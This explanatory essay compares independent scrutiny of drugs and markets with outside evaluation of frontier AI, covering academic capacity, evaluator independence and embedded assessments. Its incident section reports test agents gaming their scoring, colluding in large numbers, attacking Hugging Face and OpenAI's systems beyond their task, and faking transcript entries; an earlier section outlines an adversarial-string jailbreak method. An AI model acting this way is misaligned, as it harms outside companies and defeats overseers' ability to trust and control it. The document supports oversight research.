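Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999 based on trials that were not designed to test its effects on the heart. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic, an academic hospital, combined the results of 42 trials in a meta-analysis. The trials assigned 15,560 patients to rosiglitazone and 12,283 to other treatments or a placebo, according to Tanne, in *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death*.

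Nissen and Wolski found the trials in journals, on the FDA's website and in GlaxoSmithKline's online registry. Many had never appeared in a journal. The company had agreed in 2004 to publish its trial results to settle a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of hiding bad news about an antidepressant.

Heart attacks were rare, with 86 among the patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the others. Dividing each count by the number of patients in that group makes the drug look slightly safer (0.55 percent against 0.59 percent), but that mixes people from very different trials. Nissen and Wolski compared patients only with others in the same trial. Suppose a trial gave the drug to 200 people and a placebo to 100, and three of the 300 had heart attacks. If the drug made no difference, you would expect about two of the three to have been taking it. If all three were, the trial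 has an excess of one heart attack. The method adds up these excesses across all the trials and allows for chance.

The odds ratio was 1.43, meaning the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher on rosiglitazone. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no increase to nearly double the odds. The ratio for deaths from heart disease and strokes was 1.64, but chance could explain it.

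Two months later a panel of FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk to the heart, though nearly all wanted to keep it on the market. The FDA added its most prominent warning to the label that year, as *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* recounts. In 2010 European regulators took the drug off the market, and the FDA restricted it so tightly that few American patients could get it.

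GlaxoSmithKline had already pooled its own trials, found a similar increase and given the analysis to the FDA in 2006. So Nissen and Wolski's contribution was to tell doctors and patients, which neither the company nor the agency had effectively done.

The risk now looks smaller and less certain. A company-funded trial of 4,447 patients, which European regulators had requested, found no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart disease. It was inconclusive on heart attacks alone because so few patients had one. The FDA asked researchers at Duke University to recheck the trial's records, and they confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

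*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that when other statisticians reanalysed the 2007 data with different corrections for rare events, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* shows how sparse the data were. In a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 recorded no heart attack, stroke or similar event in any patient, and another 21 recorded such events in only one of the groups compared.

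Nissen and Wolski had warned that they lacked individual patient records, which would have shown when each heart attack happened. GlaxoSmithKline had those records, and the FDA could demand them. In 2020 a team at Yale used patient records that the company had since agreed to share and found a 17 percent increase in the odds of a heart attack, though the increase could have been due to chance. As outsiders, Nissen and Wolski could raise the question using public summaries, but getting closer to an answer required patient records.

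### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s American share dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer on the NASDAQ market would offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and keep the difference, called the spread. William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University noticed that some prices hardly ever appeared. For 70 of 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, as Christie and Schultz (1994) reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*

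If dealers use only even eighths, the spread can't be smaller than a quarter of a dollar. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them again would lose at least $250, when competition might have cut the loss to $125. Christie and Schultz found that trading volume and other ordinary influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

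Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths, and the average spread fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Nothing about the companies had changed overnight, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

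The publicity led the SEC and the Justice Department to investigate, and NASDAQ introduced new rules on handling orders in January 1997 (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). Investigators obtained recordings of dealers complaining to other dealers who had narrowed a spread. In 1996, 24 firms settled with the Justice Department and agreed to let monitors listen to some of their traders' calls. Dealers later paid about $1.03 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

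Some economists rejected the charge of collusion. Paul Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, blamed the practice of sending customers' orders to a favoured dealer regardless of the price that dealer quoted. On the other side, Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied shares that moved to another exchange and found that spreads fell immediately for those whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the rest. Barclay disclosed that the investors suing the dealers had retained him as a consultant. Nissen's research centre had likewise received money from Takeda, which made a rival diabetes drug. University scientists often have such ties, but in both disputes critics could obtain much of the same data and check the work.

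Neither pair of researchers could demand a document or change a rule. They relied on information that had already been disclosed (the dealers' quotes and the company's registry) and on agencies that had the power to act.

### How regulators keep up the supply

Regulators in the three older fields also support universities, partly so that they have people to hire. In 2011 the FDA began funding Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation, which now include centers at the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins and one run jointly by Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. Professors and FDA scientists work there on problems that no single company has much reason to solve, such as how to measure whether a rare-disease treatment works. Students and young scientists learn how drug reviews work, and some of them later join the agency.

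Central banks need no special programme to recruit academic economists. The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington has employed more than 400 economists with doctorates and recruits new ones through the same annual job market as universities. It lets them publish in academic journals, so an economist who spends five years there can still become a professor. This partly makes up for pay that is lower than at an investment bank. Few bank examiners have doctorates, though, and universities teach very little about how to examine a loan file.

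The NRC gives universities grants for scholarships, fellowships and young faculty in nuclear engineering. Students who take the money must work for some time in a nuclear-related job, which can be at a company, so the scheme trains staff for the industry as well as the regulator. About two dozen American universities also run research reactors, and undergraduates at Reed College in Oregon can qualify as licensed operators. The largest campus reactor, at the University of Missouri, produces 10 megawatts of heat, a three-hundredth of what the hypothetical Tarnbrook plant would produce. It is good for teaching and neutron experiments, but it can't show how a large power reactor would behave if a pipe broke, so the NRC turns to the national laboratories for that.

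### Models, computing power and doctorates

University AI researchers have no equivalent of those laboratories, and companies own almost all the full-sized machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or having historical importance. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025 (91.6 percent), according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and took part in five joint projects. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, which makes it hard for anyone else to reproduce or audit the training.

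By other measures, universities still dominate. Academics wrote 68 percent of AI papers in 2024, and companies wrote 11 percent. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, in which case these figures reflect corporate secrecy as well as university productivity.

University researchers have far less computing power than frontier AI companies. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting computing power from cloud companies (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). Four Nvidia H100s, which many companies use, would perform about 5 × 10²² operations a year if they ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. They would need about 2,000 years to complete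 a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which some laws start to apply.

Running a model to evaluate it takes far less computing power than training one. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, and four H100 GPUs hold 320. Compressing the weights to half that size would lose some accuracy, and the model still would not fit. Researchers could test a closed model over the internet without GPUs of their own, if they could pay for it and the developer let them.

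Universities need skilled staff as well as money for hardware. One expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that a cluster of GPUs is of little use without somebody who knows how to run it, and that companies often poach such people.

More computing power does not always produce better research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that researchers with more computing power got more citations, but did not find a strong link between computing power and whether researchers worked in a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, casts doubt even on the benefit to citations. But both studies cover published papers, and companies seldom publish the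 details of their largest training runs. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a university could check a developer's safety claims.

Governments have tried to narrow the gap. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. But NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, as Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) point out in *Open Science, Closed Models*. It also relies partly on the companies. When the pilot began in 2024, Nvidia and Microsoft contributed computing power, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on subjects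 including AI safety.

Britain has built a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, with 5,448 GPUs at the University of Bristol. Running at the same 40 percent of theoretical speed, the whole machine would take about a year and a half to complete the training run that would take four chips 2,000 years. It is a substantial public resource, but many projects have to share it.

Meanwhile, research grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation funded 19 percent of proposals in the 2025 budget year, down from 26 percent the year before, and made about a fifth fewer new grants. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on existing national systems between 2014 and 2023. A new public machine could greatly help a leading university without giving regulators many more places to look for experts.

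### Where new AI experts go

Universities still train most of the people whom the developers hire. Stanford HAI counted 442 new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024. Of these, 288 went to industry, 145 stayed in academia and nine went into government. (Recruitment by government testing bodies is a separate subject.)

Stanford HAI argues that these figures are evidence against a "brain drain", because the share of doctoral graduates entering industry fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. The number entering industry barely changed, and nearly all of the additional graduates went into academia.

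The trend may not have lasted. These numbers come from a survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose latest round covers all new computing doctorates, not just those in AI. Industry's share of graduates from American universities fell from 63 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024, then rose to 61 percent in 2025. New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell 15 percent in 2025, so there may be fewer graduates to compete for in the early 2030s.

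Figures on first jobs also leave out established professors who resign or who spend most of their week at a company. When a professor leaves, the university loses her years of experience and the students she would have trained.

Good comparisons of pay are hard to find, but leading AI developers pay much more than universities. A new computer science professor in the United States usually earns between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. Leading AI developers often advertise salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme, about $250 million over four years. Very few people get such offers, and some good researchers stay at universities for the freedom. But many AI researchers also want to work on the most capable models,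 which universities could not offer even if they raised salaries.

### What academics still do well

University researchers wrote many of the tests that developers use to advertise their models. A team at the University of California, Berkeley led the work on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Princeton researchers created SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real faults in software. This work mainly takes ingenuity and patience, and a good test can influence the whole industry. But developers soon train models that get nearly everything right, and once the questions are public they can end up in the training data. Somebody then has to write harder tests, and maintaining the old ones earns little academic credit.

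Academics are also good at auditing products already on sale. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' gender-recognition systems on 1,270 photographs of faces. The worst system misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while all three misclassified less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. When researchers checked again the following year, all three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women.

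Like Christie and Schultz, Buolamwini and Gebru needed no inside access. They could count mistakes because the right answers were known and the mistakes were common. An evaluator worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot wait for examples to turn up in ordinary use. Safeguards on the version customers use may also block answers the model could otherwise give.

Other academics study what the companies disclose. A group led by Stanford researchers scores developers on a Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers areas including training data, computing power and risk testing. The average score recently fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Companies that withhold information can be embarrassed by a low score, but they are not required to disclose it.

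### Whether open models make up for closed ones

Academics can, however, study open-weight models without the companies' permission, because anyone can download the weights. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, university scientists can inspect the internals of a near-frontier model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and publish what they find.

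A 2023 experiment shows both the value and the limits of using open models to study closed ones. A team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for strings of text that would make a model answer a harmful request. They used the weights of open models to calculate which changes to a string would make the model more likely to comply, and kept the best ones. They could not have done this directly with a closed model, but many of the finished strings also worked on closed models. Combinations of them succeeded with more than four-fifths of the harmful requests put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but with only about 2 percent of those put to Anthropic's Claude 2.

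Open models had therefore exposed a weakness that several companies' products shared, and the companies could start to fix it. But nobody could have predicted from the open models alone that one closed model would be so much more resistant than another. Developers train their models differently and add filters that a downloaded model doesn't have, so somebody has to test a particular closed model to find out whether it is safe.

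Four months is also a long time for a regulator. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and an open model matches it in May. A university team spends three months testing the open model and submits a paper in August, which reviewers accept in December. By then the original model has been on sale for most of a year, and the developer has probably replaced it. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so the lag between public releases understates how far behind outsiders are.

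The estimate is an average based on general tests of ability, so an open model could match a closed one on mathematics but be much worse at running a long cyberattack, or the other way round. The gap may not stay small, because that depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Companies that publish a model's weights often withhold the training code and data.

Still, open models give university scientists a good place to invent and check methods. If a proposed test fails to find a dangerous ability that researchers deliberately trained into an open model, regulators should not trust it on a closed one. Open models also give some warning, since a skill that appears in one is probably already present in several closed models. The small mock-up of a reactor in Idaho was similarly useful, despite its differences from a full-sized one.

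### Developers' money and credits

Much academic work on closed models depends on the developers. Trišović and Sivaloganathan examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited well-known AI models, and compared how researchers used the models with who funded the work. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, while papers whose authors received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use them and build on them.

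This doesn't prove that credits steer researchers towards closed models, because a scientist who already wants to use a closed model has more reason to apply for credits from the company that sells it. Nearly half the papers also had no identifiable funder. And a researcher who wants to test a closed model needs credits for that model. Trišović and Sivaloganathan themselves used two of OpenAI's closed models, one to sort the papers by how they used AI and the other to identify the funders.

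But a developer can withdraw credits as easily as any other access, and a professor who fears losing them may choose a research question that is less awkward for the developer. Drug researchers face similar pressure, but there are dozens of large drug companies, and a company's rivals will sometimes fund research that could reflect badly on it. Only a few companies sell access to frontier AI models, and a researcher who wants to compare those models needs access to all of them.

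The most accomplished academics are also the ones developers most want as advisers, founders and directors. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon professors behind the 2023 experiment, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chairman of its safety committee while keeping his university post. He may well make OpenAI safer in that role, but a regulator that wanted an independent expert to check OpenAI's claims would now need someone else.

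## Outside evaluators of frontier AI

A regulator that needs an expert who does not sit on a developer's board could turn to the organisations that test AI models. These outside evaluators are separate from both the developers and the government, and some see unreleased models that few professors do. Developers grant this access voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on AI verification, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

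### The organisations and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known outside evaluator. It measures how long a task an AI agent can complete without help, and investigates agents that do things nobody asked them to do. In 2024 it raised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects money from philanthropists. Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, studies how people could lose control of AI systems and how to prevent it. Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds software for analysing the long records AI agents produce. SecureBio tests models for dangerous biological knowledge.

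Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for models that deceive people or secretly work against their instructions. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and pre-release versions (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). It also planned to open a Washington office that summer because the US government had become more interested in its work (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Irregular, a business that tests models' hacking skills, raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and its customers include the leading developers.

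Two other organisations work mainly on how evaluators should behave. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop auditing standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, asks evaluators in its published standard, AEF-1, to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

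Together, these organisations employ far fewer people than the FDA's drug centre, even after the 2025 layoffs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare because evaluators lack common technical standards.

Small evaluators can easily come to depend on one developer's money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that some evaluators may also own shares in a developer, especially if they used to work for one, or may later take a job at a company they have evaluated. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. They suggest that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million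 per company on 2025 figures. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, much as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial.

METR has tried to stay independent by refusing payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

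These ties would be hard to avoid altogether. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, but they can also draw on many laboratory specialists whose salaries the industry does not directly control.

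### A test before release

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. For example, Merrow, a fictional developer, might invite a nonprofit two weeks before releasing a model to test how well the model can break into computer networks.

The evaluator and the developer first sign a contract that specifies which model the evaluator will test, for how long, what it must keep secret and what it may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually write a separate contract for each engagement and that the public rarely sees the terms. They also found that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Most outside assessments use only public information and products, which avoids the need for such contracts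 but reveals less.

The evaluator then has to establish which version of the model it has, because Merrow may still be adjusting the model and the version that goes on sale could behave differently. It also needs to know whether Merrow has switched off the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while a test with them off shows what a thief or a clever attacker might get it to do.

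Evaluators usually send their questions through an online connection that limits how much text can pass each minute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a connection with other testers and quickly reach the limit. Suppose the nonprofit has 300 hacking tasks and wants the model to try each one ten times. If each attempt uses two million tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word), the test needs six billion. At one million tokens a minute, that would take 100 hours, or just over four days without a break. If the nonprofit shared the connection equally with three other testers, it would take almost 17 days, and the model would be on sale by then.

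An evaluator that runs fewer attempts is more likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotages its work in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator that watches 300 attempts has a 74 percent chance of seeing no sabotage. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5 percent. The evaluator also needs time to interpret the results.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra shows how little time outside evaluators can get. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but ended up with only four.

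After the test, Merrow reviews the nonprofit's draft and can correct mistakes and ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help a criminal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which would give it time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long given software companies a similar grace period, which makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use. The case is weaker for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, because publishing it would not help attackers.

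Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Other evaluations are mentioned only in the developer's system card, with little about how the evaluator reached its result. The developer decides whether to release the model. The evaluator can object in public if its contract allows, but it cannot refuse approval for a model as the FDA can for a drug.

### How much confidence an audit gives

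Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much they can rely on an audit. The levels describe how thorough an audit is, so an audit of a dangerous model could still have a high level.

At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. They recommend this as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on the company's word and looks at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the third, the auditor takes still less for granted, and at the fourth it could rule out any serious deception by the company.

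They judge neither of the top two levels feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company had disclosed every important model and training run, that nobody had altered its records, and that customers were using the same model the auditor had examined. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the company's own computers. A financial auditor can ask a company's customer whether it owes the money recorded in the accounts, but an AI auditor has hardly anyone comparable to ask. A cloud company might confirm how much computing power a developer rented, but not necessarily what the developer did with it.

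Deep access also creates risks, since someone who can inspect a model's weights might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having AI systems summarise what the auditors cannot see directly. The second idea requires auditors to trust the summaries, which would also need testing.

The paper also proposes that every conclusion state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would suit AI better than an annual certificate, because a developer can change a model's behaviour within days. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more of it. They also know better than most outsiders what developers currently withhold.

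### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

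OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist investigate how AI agents had behaved in a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

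The original plan gave the evaluators two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI supplied the agents' messages to one another and about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. The company had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but they are a poor guide to how many agents joined in and how many held back.

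After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. It also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the nonprofit testing Merrow's model could in principle have finished in 15 minutes.

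The investigators could now check how complete the evidence was. They took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had withheld many transcripts, many of these messages would have had no match. The investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A dishonest company could have evaded the check by also deleting the matching messages, but it would have had to do so carefully.

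Wijk and colleagues were able to reconstruct much of what happened:

- Many agents had tasks that were impossible, because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. While looking for ways to cheat, they found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began to leave messages there.
- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.
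- Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.
- The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to learn how the scoring worked, and some agents joined although they had recognised that it was outside their task.
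- About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked, all on a small scale.

A regulator would also want to know why training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The agreement excluded all these questions, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

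The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not query the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. They could not be certain that the messages were intact, because by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held them, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed anything important.

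The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Another company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had good reason to object to sending its confidential records to a rival.

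OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. More troublingly, they admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the worry. FDA reviewers don't have this concern, because companies must go through the agency to sell their drugs.

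### Tests that reach real companies

Other misconfigured tests in 2026, some of them run with Irregular, also reached real companies. Evaluators who test AI models' hacking skills can therefore cause the harm they are trying to prevent. They need rules for how they run the tests, because disclosing who paid them or how many days they had doesn't reduce that risk.

The laboratory rules that followed the Industrial Bio-Test scandal are a rough model for tests of AI agents. One named person could be responsible for each test, and somebody outside the team could confirm beforehand that the agents cannot reach the internet and that every task has a solution. Somebody also has to watch the agents while they work, have the authority to stop them, and warn any company whose systems they reach. When a contractor builds the test and the developer runs the model, their contract should assign each of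 these jobs, or each may assume that the other has done it.

A test isolated from outside connections may reveal little about how an agent would behave in a real network. OpenAI's agents needed the shared store to install ordinary software. The store's designers had not built it to keep users apart, and an independent engineer asked to look for ways out of the test might have noticed that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

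On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would offer similar access. An evaluator with a desk at the company and access like an employee's could follow a model through training, instead of getting a nearly finished one a few days before release.

Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and be able to talk to staff and report incidents. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

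Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a common fund or from governments, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic was also talking to METR about METR doing part of the work with its own money. The Accenture arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

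Accenture also has a business interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to sell Anthropic's models to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them (Anthropic (2025)). On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition. The researchers opposed payment only if it depends on the findings.

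Accenture has the advantage of being so large that losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect it, while a small evaluator might have to close. But Arthur Andersen was also large, and it did not stand up to Enron.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four organisations and gave each a different subject.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
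|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits on access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
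| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its contract. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

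Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The restriction matters because the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased internal one. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell the board but not the public.

Apollo's terms limit what it can learn from conversations, since OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may speak to. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if one of those employees reveals something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding makes it look bad.

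### Who sets the terms

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow subjects, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that employees help investigators notice what they have missed.

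Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that researchers in its position should ideally have the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but OpenAI had itself acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.)

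OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving assessors access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. The company argued that this access could uncover failures it had not anticipated, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

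The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and some restrictions protect secrets that a competitor or foreign government would want. These are weaker reasons for letting a company approve which employees may speak to evaluators. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also handle secrets, but the companies they inspect don't choose whom they may question.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he agrees that it falls short of the promise. He doubts that Goodfire's part is an independent assessment, because it looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings may still make OpenAI's models safer.

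Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty to accept outside evaluation would change this. Evaluators can refuse bad terms, but a developer can then choose a less demanding evaluator or forgo outside evaluation. Unlike most financial auditors, METR and Transluce refuse money from the companies they evaluate, but they still need those companies' permission to work.

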